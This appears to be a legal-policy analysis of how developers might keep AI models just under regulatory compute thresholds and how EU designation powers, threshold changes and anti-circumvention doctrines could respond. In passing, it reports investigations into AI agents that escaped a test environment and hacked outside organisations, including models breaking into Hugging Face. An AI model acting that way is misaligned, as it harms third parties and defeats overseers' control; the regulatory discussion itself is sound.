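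A fixed standard becomes harder to apply when the tests change. SB 1047 referred to benchmarks in common use, but developers stop using benchmarks that have become too easy. By 2030, the common benchmarks might be ones on which no 2024 model had been tested, and companies might have withdrawn the 2024 models. Someone would have to keep copies of those models and run them on each new benchmark.

Scores also depend on how the tester runs the model. More inference compute, a coding environment or some fine-tuning can raise them a lot, so a developer that wanted to avoid coverage could test its model without these. SB 1047's definition of a hazardous capability included abilities that appeared only after outside experts had fine-tuned the model, but its equivalence clause set no test conditions.

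Leaving the measurement to developers alone is unwise, but they have a commercial reason not to understate their results. A company that wants customers will usually publish its best scores next to its rivals', which makes it hard to tell a regulator that the same model is far behind.

### Drug analogues and the seller's knowledge

No state bill on frontier models appears to use the words "substantially similar" to decide which models it covers. California's SB 53 applies the phrase to information that is already publicly accessible in a "substantially similar form", as the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) shows. The closest wording for models was SB 1047's "similar or greater performance" and the repealed New York clause on distilled models with "similar or equivalent capabilities".

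US drug law has used the phrase "substantially similar" since 1986, when Congress passed the Controlled Substance Analogue Enforcement Act. Chemists had been altering banned drugs just enough to produce molecules that were not on the government's lists. The Act treats an analogue as a Schedule I drug, the most restricted class, if it is intended for human consumption. As Rory Little explains on SCOTUSblog, an analogue is substantially similar to a controlled drug in both its chemical structure and its effect on people. A substance also meets the effect requirement if the seller claims or intends that it has such an effect.

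Requiring similarity in both structure and effect keeps the Federal Analogue Act from covering every strong stimulant. It also gives prosecutors a known drug to compare with, while SB 1047 would have provided no such reference point. But similarity can be hard to prove. In *United States v. Forbes* (1992), chemists disagreed about whether a drug called AET was similar in structure to two controlled ones, and a federal court in Colorado held that the Act was too vague to apply to it. The government responded to such difficulties by defining what was banned more exactly. It added AET to its list of controlled drugs, and in 2025 Congress banned a whole class of fentanyl-related substances, defined by specific changes to the molecule.

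In *McFadden v. United States* (2015), a man convicted of selling "bath salts" argued that he had not known they were regulated as analogues. The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously rejected the lower courts' view that it was enough for him to have intended the substance for human consumption. According to the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOTUS clarifies the knowledge requirement* (2015), the government can prove knowledge by showing either that the defendant knew the substance was controlled under one of the two drug laws, or that he knew the specific features that made it an analogue, even if he did not know the law. The Court added that a knowledge requirement reduces the risk of unfairness from vague wording, because it protects people who had no idea what they were selling.

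An AI law with civil fines would need less proof than a criminal one, but the second way of proving knowledge in drug cases would also work well for AI. A developer would be liable if it knew that its model matched a covered model on the relevant tests, whether or not it had read the statute. However, a developer could avoid knowing by declining to run the tests, whereas a drug seller usually knows what the product does. Criminal courts can treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge, but proving it takes time, so a duty to test would be simpler.

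### Substantially identical securities

Tax law uses a narrower phrase, "substantially identical". An investor who sells shares at a loss can usually deduct the loss, and so has an incentive to sell, claim the deduction and buy the same shares back. Section 1091 of the Internal Revenue Code, the "wash-sale rule", disallows the deduction if the investor buys substantially identical securities within 30 days before or after the sale.

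Suppose an investor buys a share for $100, sells it for $70 and buys it back a week later for $72. The investor can't deduct the $30 loss now, but adds it to the cost of the new share, which becomes $102 for tax purposes. If the investor later sells at $110, the taxable gain is $8 instead of $38. The investor loses only the advantage of deducting the loss sooner, so some vagueness in the rule is tolerable. But a developer that guesses wrong about whether a vague rule covers its AI model could lose 3% of its worldwide turnover.

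The rule applies whatever the investor's motive, but it is easy to avoid. Shares in two different companies are ordinarily not substantially identical, even if their prices move together, so an investor can sell shares in one oil company and buy shares in another the same day. Many investors also switch between funds that track slightly different share indexes. An AI clause limited to "substantially identical" models would have the same weakness. It would apply to copies, which derivative clauses already cover, but not to an independently trained model with the same abilities.

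The reporting rules for wash sales are more useful to copy. Brokers must report a wash sale only when the investor buys back a security with the same identification number in the same account. Investors must work out the harder cases themselves. The EU similarly uses a precise trigger for notification and a broader test for the underlying duties. However, investors know which securities they bought, whereas a provider may not know how its model compares with the most advanced ones.

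### Wording that a regulator could enforce

An equivalence clause could apply only above a floor, such as 10^24 FLOP, to exempt hobbyists and most universities. Before releasing a model above the floor, developers would test it against reference models that the regulator had named in advance. The regulator would also publish the margin of error and the test conditions, including tools and inference compute, but keep some questions secret so that developers could not train on them. If a developer advertised its model as equal to a reference model, the law could presume that it was, much as drug law takes into account sellers' claims about their products.

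The duties should begin when the developer has the results, or should have had them. That would give the developer the protection that the defendant in *McFadden* sought without rewarding it for not running the tests. The regulator could update the general reference models every year and keep separate, fixed tests for abilities such as helping to make biological weapons.

The developer with 9 × 10^24 FLOP would have to run the tests even though its declared total is below the EU's threshold. If distillation had made its model as capable as a reference model, the developer would have to notify the regulator. If the model fell clearly short, the developer would file the scores and have no further duties. A model trained with 9 × 10^23 FLOP would be below the floor for testing, so the regulator would have to lower that floor as training became more efficient.

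## Regulators' power to designate models and to move the threshold

An equivalence clause has to define in advance how similar two models must be to count as equivalent. A legislature can postpone that question by letting a regulator examine models one at a time and designate those that the duties apply to. It can also let the regulator change the threshold for everyone. The European Commission has both powers. In California and New York, extending the law to models trained with 10^26 operations or fewer would take an act of the legislature.

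### How the Commission designates a model

Under Article 51(1)(b) of the AI Act, a general-purpose model has systemic risk if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. The Commission can open a case on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise it on the Act.

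According to the European Commission's *Article 90* page, the scientific panel can alert the AI Office if it has reason to suspect that a model "poses concrete identifiable risk at Union level" or meets the conditions in Article 51. The alert must describe the facts and give the panel's reasons. After informing the AI Board, on which the member states sit, the AI Office can use its powers to demand information and evaluate the model. It can therefore investigate a provider that reports 9 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the 10^25 threshold, on the panel's suspicion alone.

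The drafting is slightly inconsistent. Article 52(4), reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 52* page, mentions designation after an alert about a concrete risk but not after one about the conditions in Article 51. A provider could argue that the second kind of alert cannot lead to designation, but the Commission could act on its own initiative and use the alert as evidence.

Annex XIII lists what the Commission has to consider:

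- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the training data
- training compute, or substitutes for it such as cost, time and energy use
- the types of input and output, with biological sequences as an example
- benchmarks and evaluations, including autonomy, adaptability and access to tools
- reach in the EU market, which the Commission presumes to be high if at least 10,000 registered business users have access
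- the number of registered end users

Under Recital 111, which Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER V* page reproduces, a designation should rest on "an overall assessment" of these criteria, so a model need not meet all of them. The criteria cover much of what the compute total leaves out, including what a student model learned from its teacher. The European Commission writes in its frequently asked questions that autonomy or tool use "can be decisive" in a designation.

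The word "impact" seems to let the Commission designate a weaker model because many people use it. But the model's provider could make a good case that wide use is not enough, since Article 3(65) defines systemic risk as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models.

The Commission should give the provider a hearing before designating its model. Its July 2025 guidelines describe a hearing only for providers above the threshold who dispute their classification. These providers receive a draft of the decision in advance and can see their file. But the guidelines base these rights on Article 41 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which applies to any individual decision that would harm the person concerned, including a designation.

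### When the duties begin

The European Commission distinguishes two kinds of designation in the guidelines. The one described so far, under Article 52(4), applies to models that the compute threshold does not catch. The other, under Article 52(1), applies when a provider should have notified the Commission and did not. The starting date for the duties is different:

| Situation | Who has to make the case | Duties begin |
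|---|---|---|
| Above 10^25 FLOP, provider notifies | Provider, if it disputes the classification | When the model meets the condition in Article 51(1)(a) |
| Above 10^25 FLOP, provider fails to notify | Commission must find the breach | When the model met that condition, and the provider may also be fined |
| At or below 10^25 FLOP, Commission designates | Commission | When the Commission informs the provider of its decision |

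Suppose the developer that declared 9 × 10^24 FLOP releases its model in March, the panel sends an alert in June, and the Commission designates the model in November. If the declared figure was true, the developer has no systemic-risk duties for the eight months between release and designation. If it hid a training phase and the real total was 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, the duties apply from the moment the model qualified, and the developer can be fined for the whole period.

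That is a sensible way to treat evasion, but it makes avoidance almost free of risk. At worst, a developer that deliberately stays below the threshold later gets the duties it would otherwise have had from the start.

Under the EU AI Act, some developers of models below the 10^25 FLOP threshold already have safety and security duties, because a sufficiently capable model qualifies without any decision by the European Commission. According to its FAQ, however, the Commission does not expect providers below the threshold to comply with these duties unless it has designated their model. The FAQ cannot change the Act, but a provider that relied on it would be hard to fine for negligence. In practice, then, designation is the only way to reach a capable model below the threshold.

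A provider can ask the Commission to reassess a designation after six months. The request must give "objective, detailed and new reasons" that have arisen since the decision. If the Commission maintains the designation, the provider must wait another six months before asking again.

A designation should also cover the provider's later versions from the same pre-training run, since the Commission treats them as one model. A provider could escape the designation by starting a new pre-training run just below 10^25 FLOP, and the Commission would then have to start the designation process again.

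### Arguing that a model above the threshold is safe to exclude

Under Article 52(2), a provider whose model is above the threshold may argue in its notification that the model "exceptionally" presents no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. The European Commission places the burden of producing evidence on the provider, and the provider's arguments must be strong enough to call the presumption of systemic risk "manifestly" into question.

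The more promising argument is that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones. The provider should support it with benchmark results, or with forecasts if training is unfinished. The Commission strongly advises adding details such as the model's design, data processing and expected tools. It also considers how far the model's compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. A provider whose model used 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP should therefore have a much easier case than one whose model used 5 × 10^25, particularly if the leading models use 5 × 10^26.

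A provider can also concede that its model has high-impact capabilities but argue that it presents no systemic risk. This seems unlikely to succeed. The Commission does not accept safeguards as a reason, since it regards them as managing a risk that the model still presents.

If the Commission rejects the arguments, the duties continue. If it accepts them, the duties end when it informs the provider, who must notify the Commission again if the relevant facts change substantially. The Commission can also designate the model later under Annex XIII.

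A quick and predictable procedure would give developers less reason to avoid the threshold, because a developer with an unremarkable model could cross it, file its scores and be released from the duties. However, filing arguments does not suspend the duties, and Article 52 sets no deadline for the Commission's answer. A developer that could get under the threshold by using 9% less compute may find that simpler than seeking release.

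The burden of proof also changes abruptly at 10^25 FLOP. Suppose two equally capable models were trained with 9.9 × 10^24 and 1.01 × 10^25 FLOP, a difference of about 2%. The Commission would have to justify designating the first model, but the provider of the second would have to argue that its model should be exempt.

### No known designations by December 2026

As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have designated any model under the AI Act. Article 52(6) requires it to publish and update a list of systemic-risk models, subject to protecting trade secrets, but no such list seems to be public.

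In August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a "Very Large Online Search Engine" under the Digital Services Act (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). That category depends on the number of users. The designation does not make any of OpenAI's models a systemic-risk model under the AI Act, which is a separate law.

The Commission's best-known AI Act case so far is about whether the Act covers models that escape from a test environment, so it also does not address whether a company trained a model with enough compute. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations.

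The lack of designations is weak evidence about whether the power works. The Commission gained its enforcement powers only in August 2026, and the most capable models are probably well above 10^25 FLOP anyway. According to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, the AI Office relies mainly on technical discussions with companies and expects to use its formal powers when those are not enough. It could persuade a provider to accept extra duties by mentioning designation, and outsiders might never hear of it.

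### ESM3 and the general-purpose requirement

The most detailed public argument for designating a particular model concerns ESM3, a family of models for designing proteins. A user gives ESM3 part of a protein's amino-acid sequence, three-dimensional structure or function, and it predicts the rest. Its predictions can help researchers develop vaccines and treatments, but they might also help someone design a biological weapon.

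In *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026) divide a biological attack into seven steps, from forming the intention to releasing the agent. They judge that ESM3 could make four of these steps easier: designing the agent, building it, learning from tests and turning it into a weapon. They call these ratings subjective and did not test them. They also cite researchers who think current biological tools are unlikely to add much to real-world risk, so the evidence of danger is modest.

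Their legal analysis is more persuasive. Annex XIII names biological sequences, and Recital 110 mentions lower barriers to weapons development as a systemic risk. But Article 51 applies only to general-purpose models, so the Commission cannot designate ESM3, however dangerous, unless it first finds that ESM3 is a general-purpose model.

The Act leaves some room for that finding. Recital 98 treats a model as general if it has at least a billion parameters and its developer trained it by self-supervision on a large amount of data. The smallest ESM3 model has 1.4 billion parameters. The Commission's guidelines leave much less room. Their criteria are training compute above 10^23 FLOP and an ability to generate language, or to produce images or video from text, whereas ESM3 produces proteins. The guidelines also give a model built to simulate "physical systems" as an example of one that is probably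 too narrow.

The smallest version may fail the compute test too. Qureshi and colleagues give its training compute as 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP, but their figures for its parameters and training tokens imply a much lower total:

6 × (1.4 × 10^9) × (7.71 × 10^11) ≈ 6.5 × 10^21 FLOP

The higher figure probably belongs to the largest version, which has 98 billion parameters. But the smallest version, which anyone can download, appears to fall below the guidelines' criterion for a general-purpose model by a factor of about 15.

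Under the guidelines, a model that does not meet the criterion is still general-purpose if it "exceptionally" shows significant generality and can perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The Commission could argue that predicting structures, identifying functions and designing new proteins are distinct tasks. The provider would reply that they all belong to one narrow field.

Even then, the Commission would have to show that ESM3's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced general-purpose models. ESM3 cannot write software or answer legal questions, so a comparison across all capabilities would not show equivalence. But Annex XIII refers to the state of the art for each type of input and output, which suggests comparing a protein model with other protein models, and ESM3 might qualify on that basis.

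Qureshi and colleagues propose four remedies. The Commission could interpret "general-purpose" broadly and designate ESM3 now, which they consider the easiest short-term option. It could revise its guidelines to include models that are general within one field. Legislators could amend Article 51 to let the Commission designate a dangerous model even if it is not general-purpose. The EU could also use other laws, such as export controls on biological models.

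Revising the guidelines first seems best, because a designation that contradicts the Commission's own examples would invite a court challenge. Amending the Act would be more reliable but slower. None of these steps would have much effect on the smallest version of ESM3, since people who have already downloaded it can keep using it. The provider still controls access to the larger versions and already filters their use for safety.

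Nothing suggests that ESM3's developer designed it to avoid the Act, but the case shows a limit on designation as an anti-avoidance tool. A developer that trained a powerful specialist model might be able to argue that the model is not general-purpose and so cannot be designated. The developer with a language model at 9 × 10^24 FLOP could not argue this, because its model generates text and is far above 10^23 FLOP.

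### Changing the 10^25 threshold

The Commission can also change the threshold. Article 51(3) provides that it "shall adopt delegated acts" to amend the threshold or add benchmarks "when necessary" to reflect the state of the art. The Commission therefore has a duty to act, but it largely decides for itself when that duty arises. Once it adopts a delegated act, the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, have three months to object and can extend that by another three. This process is much faster than amending the Act.

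Governments have been asking for a change since before the duties applied. In January 2025, Bertuzzi and Comte (2025) reported in *EU threshold for AI models with 'systemic risk' needs reviewing, France urges* that France wanted a new threshold by that August. In July, Bertuzzi (2025) reported that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their own companies, and that experts including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio supported a revision. Bertuzzi also reported that the Commission would brief member states on its plans in September. The Commission had not committed to a change by April 2026, and the threshold is still 10^25.

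The Brussels think tank CERRE (2025) argues that the compute threshold may quickly become a poor proxy for risk. That is a reason to change the threshold, but whether to raise or lower it depends on what "the state of the art" means.

One possibility is that the threshold should keep catching models as capable as those that took 10^25 FLOP when EU legislators agreed on the Act in December 2023. If algorithmic progress halves the compute needed every nine months, the figure falls by a factor of 16 in three years:

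10^25 / 2^(36/9) ≈ 6 × 10^23 FLOP

The other possibility is that the threshold should stay at the same distance from the largest models. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, cite growth in training compute of four to five times a year. At four times a year, the threshold rises by a factor of 64:

10^25 × 4^3 = 6.4 × 10^26 FLOP

These answers differ by a factor of about 1,000. The mention of "algorithmic improvements" in Article 51(3) supports the lower answer, while the Act's moving definition of high-impact capabilities supports the higher one. The higher answer probably fits the text better, although the threshold would then no longer cover models more capable than any that existed when the legislators chose 10^25.

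A higher threshold would also make designation more important. If the Commission raised the threshold to 10^26 FLOP, a developer that had planned to use 5 × 10^25 FLOP would fall below it without any avoidance. The Commission would then have to find any dangerous models between the old and new thresholds and justify designating each one.

A lower threshold would catch the developer at 9 × 10^24 FLOP, and the possibility of one might discourage others from training just below the current threshold. A lower threshold could also impose duties on companies that had planned in good faith around the old one, so a delegated act that made the change should give providers of existing models time to comply.

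### How many models would cross each line

In April 2025 about 30 publicly available models were above 10^25 FLOP and two were above 10^26, according to estimates that Kumar and Manning cite. They forecast how many there would be by the end of 2028:

| Threshold | Median forecast | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| More than 10^25 FLOP | 165 models | 103 to 306 |
| More than 10^26 FLOP | 81 models | 45 to 148 |

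They began with the total compute available for AI. One estimate put its growth at 3.4 times a year and another at 6.3 times. They gave the lower estimate three times as much weight as the higher one, which produced annual growth of about 4.1 times. They then assumed that developers would spend 40% of this compute on training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. They divided the training compute among models of different sizes in the same proportions as in 2017 to 2023, and counted the models above each threshold.

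The forecast depends heavily on those proportions staying the same, and the paper acknowledges that its weights for the two growth rates are subjective. The forecast also includes models that companies may never offer in the EU, and it may miss others because its data cover only notable models. It still gives a useful idea of scale. Raising the EU's threshold to 10^26 would remove about half of the models in the median forecast.

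Kumar and Manning also considered a threshold that moves with the largest training run. If it covered every model within a factor of ten of the largest, it would catch a median of 14 to 16 new models a year. That number would stay fairly stable through 2028, so a regulator could plan its staffing around it.

However, a developer could not know whether it was covered without knowing how much compute its largest competitor had used, which is often secret. The regulator could solve this by publishing a figure once a year. Like a moving capability standard, this threshold would also need a fixed test for specific dangers.

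### State agencies can recommend more than they can change

California's SB 53 gives no agency the power to designate a model or change the 10^26 threshold. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the state's Department of Technology must report to the legislature on whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". It must consider how easily developers can tell before training whether the law will cover them, and whether outsiders can verify this. These are good criteria for a clear rule, but the legislature doesn't have to follow the department's recommendations.

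Under the version of SB 1047 that Governor Newsom vetoed, California's Government Operations Agency would have set the compute thresholds for new and fine-tuned models by regulation from 2027 and updated them every year. A new Board of Frontier Models would have had to approve the regulations. If the agency had failed to act in time, the original thresholds would have stayed in force.

The agency could not have removed the separate condition that training cost more than $100 million. At two dollars per chip-hour, $100 million buys about 8.9 × 10^25 operations. Lowering the compute threshold from 10^26 to 10^25, for example, would therefore have added only models trained with between 8.9 × 10^25 and 10^26 operations, because cheaper models would have failed the cost test. A legislature that delegates the power to update one threshold has to check that another threshold does not make that power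 useless.

New York's Department of Financial Services can make regulations under the amended RAISE Act, but it probably could not use them to lower the threshold of 10^26 operations, because an agency ordinarily cannot use a general rulemaking power to change a figure in the statute. The annual recommendations from the office that administers the Act will not change the figure either. A New York developer that stops at 9.9 × 10^25 operations therefore stays under the threshold unless the legislature lowers it.

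### Apple's iPadOS

The Commission has already designated a product that fell below a numerical threshold, under the Digital Markets Act. The Act regulates large online platforms and has its own ban on splitting services to avoid it. It presumes a company is a "gatekeeper" if, among other things, its service has at least 45 million monthly end users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU. After a market investigation, the Commission can also designate a company that falls short of these numbers.

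In September 2023 the Commission designated Apple as a gatekeeper for iOS, the iPhone's operating system, but not for iPadOS, the iPad's operating system, which had too few end users to meet the threshold. After an investigation, it designated iPadOS as well on 29 April 2024. It found that iPadOS had 11 times the required number of business users and that its end-user numbers were close to the threshold and likely to rise. It also found that both groups were locked in, because consumers who owned other Apple devices were reluctant to switch and businesses, such as game developers, needed access to those consumers.

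The case shows that the Commission can use such a power successfully, though the conditions were unusually favourable. The Commission already regulated Apple for a very similar product, one of the two numbers was far above the threshold, and it could count users. It also did not have to prove that Apple had deliberately kept the number of iPad users low. An AI case would depend on contested comparisons of capability and would probably involve a company that the Commission knew less well.

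The investigation took nearly eight months, and Apple then had six months to comply. A delay of nearly 14 months was tolerable for an operating system, which lasts for many years, but a leading AI model may be out of date by then. The AI Act avoids the six-month wait, because the duties begin as soon as the Commission informs the provider, but it does not shorten the investigation.

### Reach, certainty and resources

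The Commission can designate a model regardless of how its developer stayed below the threshold. It needs to show only that the model is general-purpose and that its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. It does not have to decide whether an experiment really failed, whether two training branches are one model, or whether a company trained on a competitor's outputs.

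The power to designate models creates uncertainty for developers. A developer at 9 × 10^24 FLOP can calculate its compute before training, but it cannot predict how the Commission will weigh the seven criteria in Annex XIII. The AI Act reduces this problem by starting the duties only after designation, so an honest developer does not have to guess whether they apply and cannot be fined for not meeting them earlier. However, it might still need to carry out a full risk assessment at short notice while customers are using the model.

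Regulators need staff to use this power. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported in July that 36 people worked in the unit that evaluates models. If the median forecast for 2028 is right and the team stays the same size, each person will have between four and five models above 10^25 FLOP to watch, before anyone looks at models below the threshold. According to the Chinese journalist 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, the European Parliament's rapporteur on the Act, Brando Benifei, complained that the EU had learned from a company's blog post that two OpenAI models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. If a regulator learns of incidents involving the most prominent companies this way, it is unlikely to notice a capable model from a lesser-known company.

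The scientific panel could help, but it started late. *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models' enforcement gap* (Bertuzzi, July 2025) reported that the Commission planned to rely on the panel's alerts during the year before its own full investigative powers began. *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (European Commission, 2026) announced the appointment of the panel's 60 members on 1 June 2026, ten months into that year.

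Political pressure is likely to affect both powers. Governments with their own AI companies have strong views about the threshold, as France and Germany have shown, even though a change to it applies to every provider. A designation names one company, so that company and its government have more reason to object. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, reports that the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, has promised to keep enforcing the rules while acknowledging US opposition to international regulation. The Commission might still hesitate to designate an American model below the EU's threshold, or a European one that its home government is promoting.

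The Commission could make designation faster and more predictable without new legislation. It could announce that it will examine any general-purpose model trained with more than, say, 3 × 10^24 FLOP if the provider advertises scores equal to those of known systemic-risk models. It could also commit to answering each alert from the panel within three months and publishing its reasons, with trade secrets removed. Developers would then know when to expect an investigation, and those who stopped just below 10^25 FLOP to delay designation would gain less time.

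## Anti-circumvention clauses in threshold laws and AI bills

An anti-circumvention clause forbids an arrangement, or requires officials to disregard it, because the people who made it were trying to escape a rule. By contrast, the European Commission can designate a model without asking why its training compute stayed below 10^25 FLOP. Other laws with numerical thresholds use anti-circumvention clauses, but neither the EU AI Act nor the California and New York statutes use one to protect a compute threshold.

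### Circumvention in the AI Act

The AI Act mentions circumvention of its rules in provisions about AI systems (finished applications), but not in those about general-purpose models. The clearest example is Article 80(7). The Act treats many systems used in sensitive areas, such as recruitment, as high-risk, but a provider may classify its own system as an exception. According to the European Commission's *Article 80* page, a national authority that disagrees can require the provider to comply by a deadline, and the provider faces a fine if it does not. A provider that misclassified its system "in order to circumvent the application of requirements" faces a fine even if it then complies.

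This design is sensible because the provider's motive affects only the fine, so an authority can bring the system under the rules without proving that motive.

Other provisions address circumvention regardless of motive. The Act restricts police use of "real-time" facial recognition and similar tools, and a police force might try to avoid the restriction by adding a few seconds' delay. The definition of "real-time" in Article 3(42), which Osborne Clarke reproduces, therefore includes "limited short delays in order to avoid circumvention". Recital 22, reproduced on DATUREX's *Recital 22* page, gives a similar reason for covering some systems that operate outside the EU but supply their output to a company inside it.

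The EU AI Act's articles on classifying and supervising general-purpose models contain no anti-circumvention clause. A provider that reduces its training compute to stay under 10^25 FLOP breaks no rule by doing so, even if its internal emails show that avoiding the threshold was its only reason.

### The corporate-formalities clause in SB 1047

The vetoed California bill SB 1047 came closer to a purpose-based clause, though it was about who pays for a violation. Under section 22606(c)(2) of the enrolled text from the California Legislature, a court would have had to "disregard corporate formalities" and hold affiliated companies jointly and severally liable if it found two things:

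- In developing their corporate structure, the affiliates "took steps to purposely and unreasonably limit or avoid liability".
- As a result, the structure "would frustrate recovery of penalties, damages, or injunctive relief".

Joint and several liability means that the state can collect the whole amount from any one of the companies. Suppose a parent company sets up a subsidiary with $1 million in the bank, and the subsidiary trains a covered model for $130 million on chips that the parent lends it. If a violation had caused harm, the penalty for a first offence could have reached 10% of the compute cost, or $13 million. Under the clause, the state could have recovered the $12 million that the subsidiary lacked from the parent.

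Both conditions limit the clause. Companies routinely use subsidiaries to limit liability, so that purpose alone would not have been enough. The steps also had to be unreasonable. Nor would the clause have applied to a subsidiary with enough money to pay, because its structure would not have frustrated recovery. The phrase "the development of the corporate structure" may leave a gap. A company that moved its AI training into an empty subsidiary created years earlier for another business could have argued that nobody designed the structure to avoid liability.

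US courts can already disregard a company's separate identity when its owners abuse it. The clause would have required courts to do so, to the fullest extent the law allowed, once the conditions were met. But it would not have added up the affiliates' training compute. If their model fell outside the definition of a covered model, there would have been no violation of the developer's duties, so no one would have had to pay anything.

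A neighbouring clause voided contracts that sought to waive liability under the bill or shift it to users in exchange for access to a developer's products. Without it, a developer could have required its customers to cover the penalties, without needing to restructure the company.

New York's RAISE Act began with nearly the same wording. Section 1423 of the Senate text of 5 March 2025 contains both the corporate-formalities clause and the ban on shifting liability by contract. The version Governor Hochul signed that December omits both and instead preserves a developer's right to argue that someone else was responsible for the harm. The March 2026 amendments did not restore either provision, and California's SB 53 has no equivalent.

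### Companies acting in concert

SB 1047 usefully defined a "person" to include a "group of persons acting in concert", and the New York State Senate text of 2026 keeps that definition. SB 53 does not define "person".

This may matter when affiliates divide a training run, as in the earlier example of two companies using 7 × 10^25 and 5 × 10^25 operations on one model. New York could argue that the two acted in concert and were therefore a single person that used 1.2 × 10^26 operations. The definition may close a gap that remains in California's text.

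The state would have to prove coordination, which is easier than proving intent to avoid the law. Contracts, shared staff and transfers of weights would all be evidence. The definition would also exclude most independent modifiers, since downloading an open model and training it further does not by itself amount to acting in concert with the original developer.

### Interpretation by purpose

Courts can sometimes defeat an avoidance scheme by interpreting a law in light of its purpose. EU courts routinely do this, considering a provision's wording, its context and what the legislature was trying to achieve. Section 5(b) of California's SB 53 similarly provides that the act "shall be liberally construed to effectuate its purposes".

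This works best where the law's wording leaves room for interpretation. Suppose a provider divides a network into two parts, trains each with 6 × 10^24 FLOP, and sells them only as a pair because neither is much use alone. The provider claims that these are two models, each below the EU's threshold. The AI Act does not define where one model ends and another begins, so a court could reasonably treat the pair as one model trained with 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP.

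No court could read "greater than 10^25" as including a model trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP, however clear the Act's purpose. The same applies to California's 10^26 threshold, where the legislature's findings would also help a developer just below the line. The legislature wrote that the state should avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier", but accepted that models from such companies may one day pose catastrophic risks and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time". A developer at 9.9 × 10^25 operations could argue that the legislature knew about such models and decided to wait.

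### Abuse of EU law

The Court of Justice has also developed a general principle that nobody may rely on EU law for abusive or fraudulent ends. This principle does not depend on the wording of the AI Act.

The standard test comes from *Emsland-Stärke* (2000). A German company exported starch products to Switzerland and claimed the refunds that the European Community then paid on agricultural exports. The goods cleared Swiss customs and went straight back to Germany, unaltered and on the same transport. The company had met the formal conditions for a refund, but the Court held that this could still be an abuse if two tests were satisfied:

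- **Objective:** despite formal compliance, the circumstances show that the purpose of the rules has not been achieved.
- **Subjective:** the person intended to obtain an advantage from the rules by artificially creating the conditions for it.

In *Halifax* (2006), the Court applied the principle to value added tax (VAT). Halifax, a British bank, wanted to build call centres but could recover less than 5% of the VAT on its purchases, because most banking services are exempt from the tax. It routed the construction work through related companies so that the group could recover all the VAT. The Court held that such transactions are abusive if they produce a tax advantage contrary to the purpose of the rules and objective factors show that their essential aim was to obtain it. Authorities can therefore infer the aim from how the arrangement works, without direct evidence of intent.

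When the authority finds an abuse, it treats the transactions as if the abusive part had not happened. The Court distinguished this from punishment. Repayment follows from the finding that the person was never entitled to the advantage, whereas a penalty needs a clear and unambiguous legal basis.

A developer below the compute threshold has no refund to repay, so the Commission would have to argue that freedom from the systemic-risk duties is itself the advantage. The best precedent is *Cussens* (2017). The owners of Irish holiday homes granted a long lease to a connected company, ended it within weeks and then sold the homes without VAT. The Court held that the authorities could apply the principle against abuse directly, even without national legislation on abuse. Denying the exemption left the sellers owing VAT, so the principle can result in a duty to pay.

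However, the sales in *Cussens* would normally have been taxable, and the sellers used the lease to make them exempt. Under the AI Act, by contrast, a model has no systemic-risk duties until it meets one of the conditions in Article 51, so a developer that simply trains less claims no exemption that a court could deny. Under *Halifax*, businesses may choose a structure that limits their tax. In *Centros* (1999), the Court also held that a Danish couple had not abused EU law merely by forming a company in Britain, where it did no business, to avoid Denmark's minimum capital requirement.

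The principle fits the AI Act better where a provider relies on an exclusion from the count, such as the one for publicly accessible synthetic data. Suppose the developer of the student model, which took 9 × 10^24 FLOP of training and 2 × 10^24 FLOP of data generation, puts the dataset on an obscure web page for a week purely to claim that exclusion. The Commission could call this artificial and count the data generation, which would bring the total to 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP. The presumption in Article 51(2) would then apply as written. But because the exclusion is in non-binding guidelines, the Commission could more simply say that it did not mean "publicly accessible" to cover a week on an obscure page.

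The principle can probably restore a duty that an artificial step removed, but it is a poor basis for creating a new duty, and it cannot support a fine by itself. The Commission's power to designate models achieves more and requires the Commission to prove less.

### Splitting services under the Digital Markets Act

Under the EU's Digital Markets Act, a company with a core platform service, such as an app store or social network, may not "segment, divide, subdivide, fragment or split" it "in order to circumvent the quantitative thresholds", according to Better Regulation's *Article 13 Anti-circumvention*. The ban covers contractual, commercial, technical "or any other means".

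A company that meets all the other gatekeeper thresholds might split a social network with 60 million monthly users in the EU into two apps with 30 million each, putting both below the threshold of 45 million. The second sentence of Article 13(1) lets the Commission designate the company anyway, under the ordinary procedure for companies that meet the thresholds, without the kind of market investigation it used for Apple's iPadOS. If the Commission merely suspects splitting, it can demand any information it considers necessary to find out.

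Article 13(1) has little force as a prohibition because the Act's main fining power, in Article 30, does not list it. Article 30 covers breaches of a gatekeeper's duties and of certain Commission decisions. A company caught splitting its service is mainly left in the position it would have been in without the split, although it can be fined for withholding information or misleading the Commission.

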